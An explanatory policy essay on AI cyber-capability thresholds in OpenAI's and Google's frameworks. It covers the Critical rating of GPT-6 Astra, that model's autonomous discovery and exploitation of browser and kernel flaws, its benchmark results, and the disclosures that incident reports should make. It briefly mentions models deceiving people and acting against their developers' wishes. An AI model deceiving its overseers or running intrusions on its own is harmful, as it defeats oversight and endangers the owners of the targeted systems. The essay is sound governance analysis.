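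OpenAI's definition of High puts the word "including" before the automated routes, which leaves room for others, such as assistance with complex intrusions, which OpenAI counts towards High. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post, objects that High requires "automating", although AI might massively boost human attackers before it automates anything. Given the word "including", this objection is less serious than it looks.

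The three tiers in the *Frontier Governance Framework* make the progression clearer. A Tier 1 model helps with known methods. Tier 2 uses much of the wording of High, but classes the capability as "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". Tier 3 can be reached by the same two routes as Critical, and its examples include "self-directed campaign orchestration". OpenAI therefore counts even a fully automated operation as uplift for the people who launch it, which fits the distinction between automation and autonomy.

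OpenAI has a separate category, "Long-range Autonomy", for a model's ability to carry out a sequence of actions long enough for a serious attack "without being directed by a human", including deceiving people where necessary. OpenAI studies this as a research category but doesn't set High and Critical levels for it. If a model reaches High or Critical in another area, the company must also report on its safeguards against the model acting against its developers' wishes.

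The table's definition of Google's threshold comes from the September 2025 version of its framework. The April 2026 version kept the threshold and added Tracked Capability Levels in certain areas (Google DeepMind, 2025, update to its post on the framework). One of these covers stealth and situational awareness, but Google puts it in the framework's part on AI research and misalignment, not the part on cyber misuse.

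### The Critical designation of GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that by 1 September the company had gathered more evidence and believed that Astra met the threshold. Astra was the first model it had placed at that level. The August statement is compatible with a probability of 10%, but the September one implies that OpenAI thought Astra had more likely than not reached Critical.

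The most relevant evidence comes from tests in which Astra looked for unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system kernel, supervised by OpenAI's security experts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that people usually steer such research by suggesting where to look and stopping the model from following dead ends. In these tests, the experts could intervene only to keep the test safe and check results, and could not offer ideas or influence the direction. Astra received a goal, the source code, ordinary research tools and up to 64 helper agents.

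Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, and asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. The experts therefore corrected the target once, but nobody told Astra how to break in. Astra also went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

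OpenAI also published scores from several sets of tests. Irregular ran FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench: software like that in OpenAI's own systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber: real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench: long attacks solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| CyScenarioBench: average success rate | 59% | 27% |

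Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI thinks Astra's memory of published flaws may have inflated this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. This makes the score less impressive, but it is a good example of a model switching approaches without anyone suggesting the alternative. OpenAI then built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

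Together, these findings are strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit flaws in well-protected software without expert help. It is less clear that Astra fully meets the exploit route, which requires success against "many" hardened critical systems. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. OpenAI's summary is also looser than the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, told reporters that Astra could do this "without a person guiding each step". That description allows a person to guide some of the steps, while the threshold requires Astra to work "without human intervention".

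OpenAI's published evidence for the strategy route is weaker. CyScenarioBench tests long attacks, but it has only ten challenges, and Astra failed about 40% of its attempts. AISI's later results on Zero Energy are better evidence, though only for a network without active defenders.

OpenAI made the designation itself, based on tests that it mostly ran or commissioned. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of Google's rules, similarly criticises Google for relying on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. OpenAI had little commercial reason to exaggerate, since the designation delayed Astra's release and restricted who could use its strongest cyber abilities, but the designation may also have been good publicity.

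A Critical rating does not show how people will use a model. On 5 November, OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for vetted security researchers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 serious Firefox flaws, and that it helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. People may have directed all of that work. A Critical rating for an attacker's model raises the prior odds that the model planned the attack, but it is not evidence from the attack itself.

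### What an incident report should disclose

OpenAI's governance framework commits it to gathering relevant information for the authorities after a reportable incident, but does not list what to include about who made the decisions. A company that claims an attack was autonomous should disclose at least the following:

1. For each of the five planning decisions, whether a person, a fixed program or a model made it, with a level of confidence. "Unknown" is an acceptable answer.
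2. The model's instructions, including playbooks and memory files, or a summary of any aim, target or order of stages they contained. The company should also state who or what wrote them, if it knows.
3. The scaffold and its version, with any rules for choosing targets, moving between stages, retrying or stopping.
4. The time and purpose of every human message during the operation, including refusals, edits and new orders as well as approvals.
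5. At least one change of plan in full, covering what the model had found, what it did next and whether the instructions called for it. The number of failures after which it did not change course belongs here too.
6. The calculation behind any percentage, speed or success rate, including what the company counted as the total.
7. Which records the investigators had, which were missing, and why they chose to publish this case.
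8. Who outside the company checked the original records, what they could see and who controlled the final text.

None of this requires working exploit code or the names of victims. Outside checks are also practical. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give four independent evaluators access to material such as source code, training data and monitoring systems. Those agreements cover the safety of OpenAI's own models, but a company could let outsiders read the transcripts of a criminal attack on similar terms.

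Sometimes a company won't have the instructions, the scaffold's rules or the human messages, particularly if it only has a victim's logs. It can still publish what it found, but it should call the attack automated and leave open who planned it.
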